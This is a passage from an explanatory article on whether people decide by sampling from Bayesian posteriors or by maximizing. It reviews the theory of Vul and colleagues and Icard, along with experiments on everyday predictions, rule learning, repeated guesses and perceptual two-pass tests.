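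The argument therefore fits quick laboratory decisions better than the drive to the airport, which Vul and colleagues also use as an example. If the drive takes half an hour and imagining the traffic takes a second, r is 1,800 and the traveller should draw about 41 samples. With that many samples, the traveller would choose much as a maximizer would, unless the two roads were almost equally likely to be faster.

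Vul and colleagues extend the calculation to choices among as many as 32 options. One sample is still best over a wide range of costs. As the cost of each sample falls, the best number rises faster when there are more options, reaching 75 in their calculations. For a given cost, the best number grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options. People's response times grow in the same way, a regularity known as the Hick–Hyman law. Earlier models could reproduce the law by assuming that people keep their accuracy constant. In the sampling model, accuracy falls as options are added, as it does when experimenters let people set their own pace. This match is useful because it concerns response times as well as choices, but it doesn't single out sampling from a posterior, since the earlier models also accumulate evidence bit by bit.

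When the answer is a quantity, such as how far to reach, the sampler can give the average of k samples. If the posterior is a bell curve with variance σ², the average squared error is σ² × (1 + 1/k). Compared with answering with the posterior mean, using one sample doubles this error, and using three raises it by a third. Whether the extra error matters depends on the target. Vul and colleagues compare this to throwing a ball of paper into a bin. Careful aim is useful if the bin is across the room, but pointless if it is directly under the thrower's hand or at the foot of a skyscraper with the thrower at the top.

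All these results assume that right answers are equally good and wrong answers equally bad. When an outcome is disastrous but rare, a few samples will usually miss it. Icard reports an estimate by Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths that someone deciding whether to text while driving would need 700 million samples to have an even chance of imagining a fatal outcome, if they sampled outcomes at their true frequency. Lieder and colleagues propose that people instead sample extreme outcomes far more often than their probability warrants, so that a single sample would include such an outcome more than 99% of the time. This would keep people from ignoring disasters, but the samples would no longer come from the posterior, and choices based on them would not match it.

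### Whether people draw more samples when more is at stake

If people control how many samples they draw, they should be closer to maximizing when the choice matters more. Vul and colleagues looked for this pattern in 25 studies of probability matching from Vulkan's 2000 review.

Vul and colleagues defined the stakes as the amount, in cents per choice, that people would gain by maximizing instead of matching. Suppose one lever pays one cent on 70% of trials and the other pays one cent on the remaining 30%. Maximizing earns 0.70 cents per trial and matching earns 0.58, so the stakes are 0.12 cents. To estimate the number of samples, they assumed that people draw until one option leads by a certain amount, and calculated the lead that would explain people's choices. If people chose the better lever 85% of the time, the lead would be about two, and reaching it would take about three and a half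 samples on average.

The estimated number of samples was higher in studies with higher stakes. The correlation between the logarithms of the two quantities was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81), which is fairly strong considering how much the studies differed in other ways.

This correlation is only weak evidence for sampling. The estimated number of samples restates how close people came to maximizing, so the finding is that people maximize more when it pays more. Anyone who can reduce the noise in their decisions by concentrating would show the same pattern. Both measures also depend on how often the better lever pays, which could produce some of the correlation by itself. And the studies used levers and similar tasks, in which people could see the frequencies directly.

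The calculation about time also doesn't show that higher stakes justify more samples. If every right answer earned ten times as much and every wrong answer lost ten times as much, the rate of reward would be multiplied by ten for every k, so the best k would stay the same. Higher stakes justify more samples only if sampling uses something whose value doesn't grow with the rewards, such as mental effort or time that could be spent outside the experiment. Vul and colleagues mention that sampling may take effort, but they leave effort out of the calculation.

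### What it takes to draw an exact sample

The calculation also assumes that each sample is an independent draw from the exact posterior. Such samples are easy to draw with two roads and known probabilities, but then maximizing is easy too. Sampling is supposed to help when there are too many hypotheses to evaluate, but exact samples are hard to obtain in those cases.

Common algorithms such as Markov chain Monte Carlo start from some hypothesis and change it step by step. They have to run for a while before the current hypothesis depends on the posterior rather than on the starting point. Vul and colleagues accept that one sample in their sense may require many such steps and a good deal of deterministic calculation. They expect this to be rather slow, and argue that the more time and computation each sample takes, the stronger the case for using few samples.

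That is true only of time that people spend again on every sample. Suppose that the traveller needs a long run of steps to reach the posterior and can then draw further samples quickly. The initial run adds the same amount of time to every decision, just as a longer drive would, so it increases the best number of samples. If acting takes as long as ten quick samples and the initial run as long as ninety, the traveller should draw about nine samples rather than one. A slow first sample is therefore not, by itself, a reason to stop after one. Successive samples from such an algorithm tend to resemble each other, though, so the later ones would help less than this calculation assumes.

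Eberhardt and Danks see a tension in the idea that people carry out a difficult Bayesian update and then fail at the much simpler task of picking the most probable answer. A good reply is that the process that produces the samples need not make their probabilities available to the rest of the brain. Similarly, someone who watches a single ball fall through a board of pegs can see where it lands without learning how probable that was. Icard adds that, under standard assumptions in computer science, a machine can efficiently sample from some distributions whose probabilities it cannot efficiently compute.

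This shows that sampling can be easier than calculating, but not that it is easy for the posteriors people need. Icard says that drawing perfect samples is typically as hard as exact calculation, and Kwisthout and colleagues showed that good approximations can be intractable too. Vul and colleagues' argument assumes that people can draw exact samples in a few hundred milliseconds. It explains why someone might stop after one sample, but not how they could draw it.

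### Whether a rational person would match

Many Bayesian models are meant to explain behaviour by showing that it is rational. Eberhardt and Danks argue that posterior matching threatens this kind of explanation, because four common claims can't all be true:

1. People learn and infer as Bayes' rule requires.
2. They choose the option with the highest expected utility, given their beliefs.
3. Experiments succeed in giving all the participants the same prior and utilities.
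4. The distribution of participants' answers matches the model's posterior.

Suppose the posterior gives three hypotheses probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the first three claims are true, everyone should choose the third hypothesis. Researchers instead count their model as successful if 40% of people choose the third hypothesis and 30% choose each of the others. Someone who chose hypotheses with these probabilities would be right 34% of the time, instead of the 40% they would get by always choosing the third.

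The sampling hypothesis gives up the second claim. Eberhardt and Danks object that rational learning would then be pointless, because people would waste much of what they had learned when making choices. The two researchers would accept matching as rational if someone identified circumstances in which it is advantageous and showed that those circumstances hold in the experiments.

Competition is one such circumstance. Suppose that food is at place X with probability 0.75 and at place Y with probability 0.25, and that two foragers who choose the same place both get nothing. If one goes to X 75% of the time, the other has a 0.75 × 0.25 chance of eating if it goes to X and a 0.25 × 0.75 chance if it goes to Y. These are equal, so neither forager can do better than matching as long as the other matches. But if foragers who meet can share the food, matching is no longer an equilibrium. It is also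 hard to see why participants would treat an experiment as a competition, since one person's right answer doesn't prevent another from giving it.

Vul and colleagues' 2014 paper describes a different situation, in which time is short and samples are slow. This meets the first part of Eberhardt and Danks's challenge. The second part requires evidence about what participants lose by drawing more samples in the experiments where people match, and the estimate of a few hundred milliseconds doesn't provide that. Many experiments also have a fixed number of trials, so a participant who answers faster earns no more.

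Other critics doubt that a model using very few samples should count as Bayesian. Vul and colleagues quote Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, who would have accepted a model with 20 samples per person as a version of the Bayesian account but considered one with two samples a different kind of theory. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?*, argues that, on a reasonable understanding of approximation, the mind does not approximate Bayesian rationality. Some of this disagreement is about whether the approximation is meant to represent the posterior or to produce good decisions. One sample represents the posterior very poorly, but a decision based on it is, on average, right only about eight percentage points less often than the best one.

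### When randomizing helps

Even if a sampler's choices are reasonable, their randomness may do no good. The standard Bayesian argument against randomizing is short. If someone takes option A with probability w and option B otherwise, their expected utility is

w × EU(A) + (1 − w) × EU(B)

This is an average of two numbers, so it can't be higher than the larger one. Someone who knows which option has the higher expected utility gains nothing by choosing at random, and usually loses.

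In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) argues that there are two good reasons to randomize anyway. First, a person may run out of time to think when the best plan they have found so far involves chance. A footballer about to take a penalty kick may have no time to work out what the goalkeeper expects, and choosing a side at random at least prevents the goalkeeper from predicting it. The second reason is limited memory, which applies even to someone who can work out the best plan without any time or effort.

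To show why memory matters, Icard imagines a driver who will pass 35 stop signs on empty roads. At each sign there is a 10% chance that a police officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20 units. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K units in wear on the car, so each stop costs more than the one before. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip three, at an expected cost of about 27.1. A driver who can't remember how many signs they have passed can't follow this plan. Always stopping costs 28.1, and never stopping has an expected cost of 70. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of about 27.4, which is less than either.

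Icard's second example involves learning. A coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with equal prior probability, and an observer with only two possible memory states has to guess which. The best strategy without randomness is to start by guessing 99% and switch permanently to 90% at the first tails. An observer who does this is right 68% of the time after 100 tosses but hardly better than chance after 500, since even the 99% coin will almost certainly have landed tails by then. The observer does better by switching back to 99% with a probability of about 3% each time the coin lands heads, which makes them right at least 77% of the time after any number of tosses above a few dozen.

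These examples show that an agent with limited memory can benefit from randomness, but they don't justify posterior matching. The driver and the observer use chance to make up for information they have lost. The traveller who draws one sample from a posterior of 0.7 gets no such benefit, because a deterministic procedure that took the same time and always picked the bridge would be right more often. In Vul and colleagues' account, randomness is a side effect of a way of deciding that takes little computation. Randomness can also be useful when choices provide information, as in Thompson sampling. This method draws a value for each option from current beliefs and chooses the option with the highest draw.

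### Belief as a propensity to sample

Icard suggests that for many everyday judgments, the posterior and the samples from it are the same thing, although the discussion so far has treated them separately. While the philosopher Frank Ramsey tied a person's degree of belief to how far they are prepared to act on it, Icard ties it to how readily their generative model produces the event. On this view, the traveller's belief of 0.7 is the tendency of their internal model of the roads to make the bridge faster on 70% of the mornings it generates.

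Icard illustrates this with a small artificial neural network that represents what is in a room. It has five units, for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, and each pair of units has a connection with a positive or negative weight. At each step the network picks a unit at random and switches it on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−net))

where net is the sum of the weights connecting it to the units that are on. After enough steps, the pattern of units that are on is a sample from a definite probability distribution over rooms. To find out what a room with a sink is likely to contain, one keeps the sink unit switched on and lets the rest run. The network produces a stove in 30% of rooms overall but in 56% of rooms with a sink.

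The network's ten weights determine the probabilities of 32 possible rooms and 80 conditional probabilities, but the network stores none of these probabilities as a number. This answers an old objection to subjective probability, that nobody could hold in their head all the probabilities they would need. It also explains how people can have precise probabilities without being aware of them, since people may not be able to detect their own propensities by introspection.

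The propensities of such a model automatically obey the rules of probability, but people's answers may not. Someone might give different answers to the same question because they drew different samples, or use different models for two versions of one question. In a well-known experiment, people judged that English words are more likely to end in "ing" than to have "n" as their second-to-last letter, although every word ending in "ing" has "n" in that position. Icard tentatively suggests that they sampled the two kinds of words separately, and that words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily. Their mistake would then be in how they used their memory, not in their degrees of belief, which could still be coherent.

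Icard doesn't claim that all beliefs are like this. If a die has five red sides and one green side, almost any adult betting on a single roll will choose red. Someone who acted on one sample would choose green one time in six. Icard says that with three samples this would fall to about one time in fifty, but the majority rule gives 2/27, or about one in fourteen, which makes the objection stronger. When the probabilities are this obvious, people must override the samples or not use any. Icard expects sampling mainly when a problem is difficult but people have a rich enough intuitive model to imagine how it might turn out. Icard acknowledges that this is too vague to predict which decisions will vary.

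It is also unclear which imagined events should count as samples. Someone who sees a snake on a path may immediately imagine a bite, even though they know that most snakes there are harmless. If people imagine extreme outcomes more often than their evidence warrants, as Lieder and colleagues propose, then either the person's propensity to sample a bite is not their real degree of belief in one, or they do in some sense believe that a bite is likely. Icard leans towards the second answer, because the propensity guides what the person does. But people can also imagine a talking snake without acting as if they might meet one, so an event does not count as a sample just because it comes to mind.

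If a person's degree of belief in a hypothesis is their propensity to sample it, then anyone who acts on one sample matches their own beliefs by definition. They may still not match the posterior, because nothing guarantees that the network's propensities change with evidence as Bayes' rule requires. To find out, researchers have to calculate the posterior independently and compare it with the distribution of people's answers.

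## Whether people's answers vary as the posterior does

Everyday quantities make this comparison possible because public records show how they vary. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film would earn in total if it had taken $10 million so far, or how long a poem was if a friend read out its fifth line. Other questions covered life spans, pharaohs' reigns and cake baking times. Each student made one prediction on each of five topics.

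For most topics, the researchers took the prior from records, such as the earnings of 5,302 films, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the answers.

The likelihood comes from assuming that someone is equally likely to come across a film at any point in its earnings. If the film has earned t so far, the likelihood of t is 1/total for every total of at least t, and zero for smaller totals. So

P(total | t) ∝ P(total) / total, for totals of at least t

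Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the median of this posterior as the best guess. The shape of the prior affects how this guess depends on t. Most films earn little and a few earn a great deal, so the best guess for a film's total earnings is always about 1.5 times its earnings so far. Life spans form a bell curve around 75 years, so the best guess is about 75 for a man of 18 or 39, but only slightly more than his current age for a man of 96. For a pharaoh's reign, the best guess is about six and a half years longer than the reign so far.

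The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones for life spans, film earnings, film running times, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives, and close to them for cake baking times. Their predictions for pharaohs' reigns were too high, but they may have had the wrong prior. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, almost twice the true figure, and a prior with this median fitted the predictions well. The researchers had no agreed distribution for time spent on hold on the telephone, so they inferred the prior from the students' predictions, which therefore could not test whether the students were reasoning as the Bayesian model does.

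A match between the median answer and the posterior median doesn't show whether people are sampling or maximizing. Suppose a film has earned $40 million. If every student wanted to keep their average error small, they would all predict the posterior median, $60 million. If each student instead drew one sample from the posterior, the median answer would still be $60 million, but a quarter of the answers would be below about $47 million and a quarter above $90 million.

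Vul and colleagues therefore compared the whole spread of the students' answers with the posterior. The two matched closely when the researchers pooled all seven topics, but pooling can hide deviations in opposite directions. The match was weaker for single topics, and predictions about life spans varied less than the posterior. Still, the students' answers varied, whereas students who all maximized from the same posterior would have given nearly identical answers.

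### Two remembered cases

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in a critique also titled *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, argued that the students may have known very little about these distributions. In their model, a person recalls just two cases, ignores any smaller than the amount so far, and answers with the smallest that remains. If neither case is large enough, the person guesses 30% more than the amount so far. Someone who remembers poems of 5 and 12 lines would predict 5 lines after hearing line 2, 12 lines after hearing line 7 and 26 lines after hearing line 20.

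Mozer and colleagues simulated crowds of people who followed this rule. On six of the eight topics, the crowds' medians were closer to the students' medians than the Bayesian predictions were. The model did worst on life spans, because it predicted that a man of 96 would live to about 125. Adding 3% instead of 30% for this topic made the model fit better than the Bayesian one. But Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) point out in *The Wisdom of Individuals* that someone who knows which percentage suits which topic already has some of the knowledge that the model was meant to do without.

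Mozer and colleagues compare their result to Francis Galton's observation at a livestock show, where visitors' guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the true weight. In the same way, a crowd's answers can reflect a distribution that no one in the crowd knows. Mozer and colleagues therefore wouldn't count a two-sample model as Bayesian. Vul and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a few samples can be enough.

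Whether each person has only two cases to draw on is a factual question, separate from that dispute. If so, their answers to many questions on one topic should show it.

Lewandowsky and colleagues tested this with 35 people, who each answered 20 questions on each of eight topics, in mixed order. For each question after the first on a topic, the computer picked a random number between zero and the person's previous answer on that topic and used it as the new amount so far. A participant who predicted that a man would die at 80 might later have to predict the life span of a man of 52.

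Under this procedure, someone who remembers two cases gets stuck. Suppose they remember deaths at 70 and 89. Once they are asked about a man younger than 70, they answer 70. The next man must then be 70 or younger, so they answer 70 again, and so on forever. Someone who samples from the posterior never gets stuck, and in the long run their answers follow the prior, whatever the first question was.

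The participants did not get stuck. In the last ten questions on film earnings, their predictions rose by an average of $8.6 million for every extra $10 million that a film had already earned. Answers rose with the amount so far on all six topics analysed, though only slightly for life spans and running times, where a Bayesian's answers should hardly rise either. The distribution of everyone's later answers was also closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the two-case model's on four of the six topics, while the two-case model did slightly better for poems and life spans.

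Rising answers are evidence against two fixed cases but not against maximizing, because a maximizer's answers rise too. The distribution of answers is more informative. If someone always multiplied a film's earnings by 1.5, each answer would average three quarters of the one before, because each question would start, on average, from half of their last answer. The participants' answers did not shrink this way, and their distribution came to resemble that of real film earnings.

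This favours sampling, but not decisively. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the prior and the response rule separately, and a maximizer who expected even obscure films to earn tens of millions could also have avoided the decline. Their results also fit a memory-based model in which people store many cases and recall a new handful for each question. If people favoured the smaller of the relevant cases to the right degree, their answers would be practically indistinguishable from samples from the posterior.

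### Rules that people keep

Categorization experiments provide another kind of evidence, because researchers can see which answers go together in one person. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed an experiment that Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley published in 1994. Participants studied nine objects, each with four binary features, and learned which belonged to category A and which to category B. They then classified seven new objects as well.

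Goodman and colleagues' model considers all the logical rules that might define the categories. The model gives short rules higher prior probability and allows for some of the examples being exceptions. To predict how many people will put an object in category A, it adds up the posterior probabilities of the rules that put the object there. These predictions explained 98% of the variation in the group's answers across the 16 objects.

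This good fit is little evidence of what any individual did. Each object can be written as four digits, one for each feature. Two of the model's most probable rules are "A if the first digit is 0" and "A if the third digit is 0". Of the objects 0110 and 1101, the first-digit rule puts only 0110 in A, while the third-digit rule puts only 1101 there.

Each object goes in A half the time whether half the participants hold each rule or every participant draws one of the two rules at random for each object. But the combinations of answers differ. A quarter of the participants would put both objects in A if they made a fresh draw for each object, while none would if they kept their rules, except by mistake.

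Goodman and colleagues looked at how often each combination of answers to the seven new objects occurred. A model in which each person holds one rule, with a 9% chance of a slip on each answer, explained 85% of the variation. The comparison model treated a person's answers as independent and used the group's percentage for each object as the probability of that answer. It explained only 24%, even though it reproduces the group averages perfectly.

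So if these people sampled at all, they seem to have sampled a rule once and kept it, rather than drawing a new one for every decision. Goodman and colleagues also cite Lamberts, who found in 2000 that when people classify the same objects many times, each person's answers vary far less than the group's percentages would suggest. People could be keeping a sampled rule, or they could be learning by holding on to a hypothesis until it fails.

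The evidence that people keep a rule is much better than the evidence that they draw it at random. Two participants might end up with different rules because they noticed different features first. Goodman and colleagues leave open how people arrive at their rules. An older model, in which people build a rule and its exceptions by simple heuristics without computing a posterior, did just as well on the combinations, explaining 86% of the variation, though it has more adjustable parameters.

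### Differences between people

The same problem affects any experiment in which each person answers once. A group's answers can match the posterior even if nobody chooses at random. For example, 70 out of 100 travellers might always take the bridge while the other 30 always take the tunnel.

The students' predictions could have varied for the same reason. Someone whose grandparents lived into their nineties may expect other people to live longer too, and would give much the same answer if asked again. In general,

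variance of single answers = variance between people's own averages + average variance within a person

An experiment with one answer per person measures only the total variation in answers. That variation should come entirely from within each person if everyone samples from the same posterior, and entirely from differences between people if everyone maximizes but holds different beliefs. A mixture is also possible, in which people sample from posteriors that differ because their knowledge differs.

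Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tried to detect the variation within a person in 2008. They asked people factual questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then had some guess again immediately and others three weeks later. As Steegen et al. (2014) recount, Vul and Pashler found a "wisdom of crowds" effect within a single person: the average of someone's two guesses was more accurate than one guess, and averaging helped more after the delay. They estimated that a second guess was worth about a tenth as much as another person's guess when made immediately, and about a third as much when made three weeks later.

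These fractions bear directly on the problem of differences between people. Suppose everyone's error has a lasting part, which varies between people with variance B, and a changing part, with variance W, which is new each time they guess. Averaging two guesses by one person leaves the lasting part as it was but halves the variance of the changing part, so the expected squared error falls by W/2. Averaging guesses by two people halves both variances, so it falls by (B + W)/2. The value of a second guess relative to another person's is therefore

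(W/2) / ((B + W)/2) = W / (B + W)

If everyone drew a fresh sample from the same posterior, the share of the total variance that comes from variation within a person would be 1, and asking yourself again would be as useful as asking someone else. On this simple model, the share was about a tenth when people guessed again immediately and a third when they guessed again after three weeks.

There is therefore good evidence that people's guesses vary, but most of the spread across the group seems to come from lasting differences between people. Vul and colleagues describe the errors in repeated guesses as independent, but this can be true of only part of the error. The immediate figure may be too low, because people remember their first guess and stay near it. That would explain why the delay helped. But people can also learn something in three weeks, or think of different facts, so a changed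 answer may not be a new sample from an unchanged belief.

Vul and colleagues also count children's causal judgments as evidence for sampling, citing Denison, Bonawitz, Gopnik and Griffiths (2013). If young children's guesses vary as a posterior does, the pattern is unlikely to depend on learning about probability at school. But as with adults, the case for sampling depends on showing that an individual child's guesses vary, not only that guesses differ between children.

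### Extrapolating a parabola

The most direct way to test whether one person's answers are distributed like a posterior is to give that person the same problem many times. Jegminat, Jastrzębowska and colleagues did this in *Bayesian regression explains how human participants handle parameter uncertainty*, using a task in which the posterior can have two separate peaks.

Seven people saw four dots near the lowest or highest point of a hidden parabola and had to place a fifth dot on the curve, further to the right. The parabola was y = w × x², with w close to 1 on half of the trials and close to −1 on the other half. The four dots had x values between −0.3 and 0.3, and the researchers added random noise to their heights. The fifth dot had an x value of 2, so the right answer was usually close to 4 or −4. After each answer, the researchers showed the true curve, so people could learn that it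 opened upwards on some trials and downwards on others.

At each of three noise levels, everyone answered 20 different problems 20 times each, in random order. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.03, 0.1 or 0.4. To see what this does to the posterior, suppose that the four dots happen to lie exactly on the curve with w = 1, and treat 1 and −1 as the only possible values. The posterior probability that the curve opens upwards is then

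1 / (1 + exp(−0.0328 / σ²))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is practically 1 at the lowest noise level, 0.96 at the middle level and only 0.55 at the highest. Someone who draws one sample should therefore answer near 4 on about 55% of the repetitions at the highest level, and near −4 on the rest.

A maximizer would give the same answer every time, apart from errors in placing the dot. The answer depends on the goal. To minimize squared error, a maximizer should answer with the posterior mean, about 0.4, even though the true curve is almost never there. If the goal is only to get the direction right, the answer should be near 4.

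People's answers to identical problems gathered around a single value when the noise was low and increasingly split between the two peaks as the noise rose. The proportion of upward answers to each problem also followed the posterior quite closely. Errors in placing the answers can't explain the split, because their standard deviation, which the researchers had measured with noiseless dots, was between 0.22 and 0.88, while the two peaks were about 8 apart.

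Jegminat and colleagues found that, at every noise level, posterior matching fitted the answers better than minimizing the squared error did. They got the same result with four other people, using parabolas whose curvature varied more. They had no parameters to adjust and used a placement error that they had measured separately.

Minimizing the squared error is a weak comparison here because it predicts answers between the peaks. When the researchers kept only answers near the more popular peak, posterior matching still fitted better on average, but the result varied a lot between people. At the two higher noise levels, the rules fitted most participants about equally well. People's switching between the peaks when they saw the same dots is therefore the main evidence for sampling. A rule that maximizes without noise doesn't predict this switching, whatever its goal, unless the options are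 exactly tied.

At the highest noise level, people switched answers less than the posterior implies. For some problems, they gave almost the same answer all 20 times. Jegminat and colleagues suggest that people judged the noise afresh on each trial and became too confident when the dots happened to line up well. A version of the model that estimated the noise afresh on each trial reproduced the overall pattern of variation better, but it was worse at predicting the answers to individual problems.

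People could also switch between peaks by sampling from memory rather than from the posterior, copying the true curve from an earlier trial with similar dots. About half of the curves they had seen opened upwards, so when the dots gave little information, their answers would split much as the posterior does.

Maximizing with noisy estimates of the odds can mimic posterior matching in the choice between bridge and tunnel, and it could do so here too. Jegminat and colleagues recognize that it would produce two peaks when the dots are noisy, but they did not fit such a model because doing so would have required estimating the size of the errors from the answers. Their results are good evidence that one person's answers to one problem can vary much as a posterior does, but they do not show whether the person was sampling from that posterior or maximizing with noise.

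## Tests of sampling against maximizing with noise

A traveller who acts on one sample makes the same choices as a maximizer whose log odds are disturbed by the right amount of noise. But a maximizer's noise must have a source, such as the eye or the process of adding up evidence, and that source determines how the noise changes from one task to another. Experiments can therefore distinguish the two accounts by varying the task.

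As a visual signal gets fainter, the log odds it supports shrink towards zero, so a maximizer would need more and more noise relative to the image to keep behaving like a sampler. If the noise comes from the visual system, there is no obvious reason why it should grow that way.

### Showing the same trial twice

In the *two-pass method*, people judge a series of stimuli and later, without being told, judge the same series again. The experimenter measures accuracy (how often they are right) and agreement (how often they give the same answer both times).

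Suppose the traveller faces the same morning twice, with a posterior of 0.7 that the bridge is faster, and draws a fresh sample each time. The two choices agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A one-sample traveller also takes the faster road 58% of the time. The bridge is faster on 70% of such mornings, so comparing a sample with the truth is statistically the same as comparing it with another sample. For anyone who matches an accurate posterior and has no other source of noise, agreement therefore equals accuracy, even when the evidence is so weak that both are close to 50%. Any further noise pushes agreement below accuracy.

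A maximizer, by contrast, makes the same mistake both times it sees an image if random specks happen to look like the signal in the wrong place. Without internal noise, it would always repeat its answer, even when performing at chance. The table compares a matcher with a maximizer whose internal noise is as large as the noise in the images.

| Accuracy | Agreement if matching | Agreement if maximizing with noise |
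|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 58% | 58% | 67% |
| 65% | 65% | 69% |
| 75% | 75% | 74% |

At 75% correct the accounts are almost indistinguishable, so the test has to use difficult trials.

Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, showed people a faint white spot and a faint black spot on a background of random visual noise and asked which came first. Three graduate students with experience of such tasks each did almost 10,000 trials. In every block of 300 trials, 50 consecutive trials exactly repeated the previous 50. Only one of the students knew that some trials would repeat.

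The researchers calculated how much internal noise a maximizer would need to produce a given accuracy and agreement, as a multiple of the noise in the images. For a matcher with no other noise, this figure would double from 0.93 at 75% correct to 1.89 at 58% correct. For all three students it stayed roughly constant, and the increase that matching predicts was far outside the margin of error. On the harder trials, the students' answers agreed more often than they were right, which is impossible for someone who matches an accurate posterior.

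This argument assumes that the posteriors are accurate. Murray and colleagues point out that someone who felt certain on every trial, and matched their answers to that certainty, would repeat every answer even if their accuracy were at chance. They see little point in a theory that needs inaccurate posteriors chosen specifically to hide the randomness that matching introduces. A habit of favouring one answer would also raise agreement without raising accuracy.

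The three highly practised participants might also have been unusual. In earlier work on probability matching with visible frequencies, some people matched and others didn't, and matching declined with practice. Murray and colleagues therefore gave a shorter version of the experiment to 22 inexperienced undergraduates, and excluded one whose repeated answers were close to random. Each did 500 trials, at contrasts chosen to give about 65% and 80% correct.

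Matching predicts more apparent noise at the harder contrast. For 17 of the 21 novices, apparent noise rose less than noiseless matching predicts. But novices probably have other sources of noise. When the researchers added internal noise as large as the noise in the images to the matching model, only 10 of the 21 fell below its prediction, about as many as expected by chance. The results are therefore evidence against noiseless matching in novices, but they can't rule out matching combined with internal noise.

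### How accurate a matcher can be

Posterior matching also limits performance. *Efficiency* is the square of the ratio between a person's sensitivity and that of an ideal observer, who uses all the information in the stimulus and maximizes. Murray and colleagues calculated the highest efficiency that matching allows, for a matcher who misses no information and has no internal noise. They compared this limit with results from two older experiments, one by Arthur Burgess and colleagues on detecting an increase in contrast and one by Horace Barlow on detecting symmetry.

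| | Increase in contrast | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 69% | 60% |
| People's efficiency | 83% | 50% |
| Highest efficiency with matching | 44% | 26% |
| Best possible accuracy with the same stimuli | 71% | 64% |
| Best accuracy for a matcher with the same stimuli | 62% | 56% |

The last two rows follow from the efficiencies. In both tasks, people did better than a matcher with perfect eyesight could have. The figure of 83% has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so it is more than two and a half standard errors above the ceiling of 44%. A habit of favouring one answer can't explain these results, because it would lower efficiency.

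This is strong evidence that practised people don't act on one sample when a perceptual signal is faint. Matching still roughly predicts how random their answers are. In most of the two-pass experiments that Murray and colleagues examined, people's apparent noise was within a factor of two of what noiseless matching predicts. A researcher who measured only the variability of people's answers at a single level of difficulty could easily mistake one account for the other.

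### Combining discrimination with estimation

In *Using Psychophysics to Ask if the Brain Samples or Maximizes*, Daniel Acuña, Max Berniker and colleagues (2015) found a different way to distinguish the accounts, by combining a discrimination task, in which people compare two stimuli, with an estimation task, in which people report the value of one.

Suppose someone has to say which of two objects is further to the right, and both positions come from the same bell-shaped prior. As in the reaching experiment, a maximizer estimates each position by averaging what they sensed with the prior mean, giving what they sensed a weight of a. This pulls both estimates towards the prior mean by the same proportion, so it never changes which one is further to the right. A maximizer's *threshold*, the smallest difference they can reliably detect, therefore doesn't depend on the prior.

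A sampler compares one draw from each posterior. The prior still pulls the two posteriors together, but the draws scatter around them, so the order of the draws is more often wrong. Compared with the maximizer's, the sampler's threshold is larger by a factor of

√(1 + 1/a)

A wide prior might give an a of 0.8 and a factor of 1.5, while a narrow prior might give an a of 0.2 and a factor of about 2.4. The estimation task shows how much weight people give the prior, so a researcher can predict the threshold without guessing a.

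Acuña and colleagues concluded that their results strongly favoured maximizing. The results mainly test whether people use very few samples, because someone who averaged k draws for each object would have a factor of √(1 + 1/(k × a)), which is only about 1.05 with 20 draws and a weight a of 0.5.

### Aiming under a displayed prior

When people have to learn a prior, an experimenter can't easily tell whether odd answers come from faulty learning or from a faulty decision. In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) displayed the prior on the screen so that no one had to learn it. They drew a hundred dots along a line and told 24 people that each dot was a child seen from above. One child, chosen at random, had thrown a ball straight ahead, and the participant saw where it landed. Longer throws were less accurate. Participants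 moved a cursor to encircle the child they thought had thrown the ball, and succeeded if the right dot was inside.

The arrangement of dots, which changed from trial to trial, was the prior, and the ball's landing point supplied the likelihood. Everyone trained on bell-shaped arrangements. One group then continued with these, a second saw single-peaked arrangements of various shapes, and a third saw arrangements that mostly had two peaks.

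The researchers compared several rules for choosing where to aim. A maximizer aims at the place most likely to catch the right child and varies only because the hand is unsteady. A posterior matcher aims at one sample. Someone who averages several samples will often aim between two peaks, where there may be hardly any children. The last rule lets people choose a place x with a probability that depends on a power of the posterior:

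P(aim at x) ∝ posterior(x)^κ

If κ is 1, this is posterior matching. As κ grows, people aim more often at the highest peak, as a maximizer would.

Models with the power rule did clearly better than the alternatives. Acerbi and colleagues compared models using a score that penalizes extra parameters, on which a difference of 10 can already count as strong evidence. On average, models with noiseless maximizing scored 173 points worse than those with the power rule, and models with posterior matching scored 422 points worse. The best model also included errors in judging the shape of the prior and occasional lapses. For most people κ was between 1.8 and 14, with a median of 6.4, and five people had values above 20.

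The traveller with a posterior of 0.7 would take the bridge on 99.6% of mornings if κ were 6.4, and on 82% if κ were 1.8. Raising a bell-shaped posterior to the power κ divides its variance by κ, so the typical participant's decisions added about 15% as much variance as a single sample would have.

When the posterior is a bell curve, averaging κ samples from it reduces the variance by the same amount as the power rule, so the researchers compared the two on trials where the posterior was far from bell-shaped. The power rule again described most people best. A randomly chosen person's answers had a 0.64 probability of coming from the power rule with lapses, compared with 0.10 for averaging.

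This rejects two forms of sampling, but not sampling in general. Averaging works well for keeping squared error small, but these participants scored only if they caught the right child. A sampler who took account of this would draw several samples, use them to estimate where the cursor would cover the most probability, and aim there. Acerbi and colleagues showed that such a person's choices closely follow the posterior raised to a power κ, which roughly equals the number of samples. The choices of a maximizer whose posterior is disturbed by random noise also closely follow a power of the posterior. The typical participant could therefore have been drawing about six samples, or drawing none and maximizing with noise.

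### Where the randomness enters

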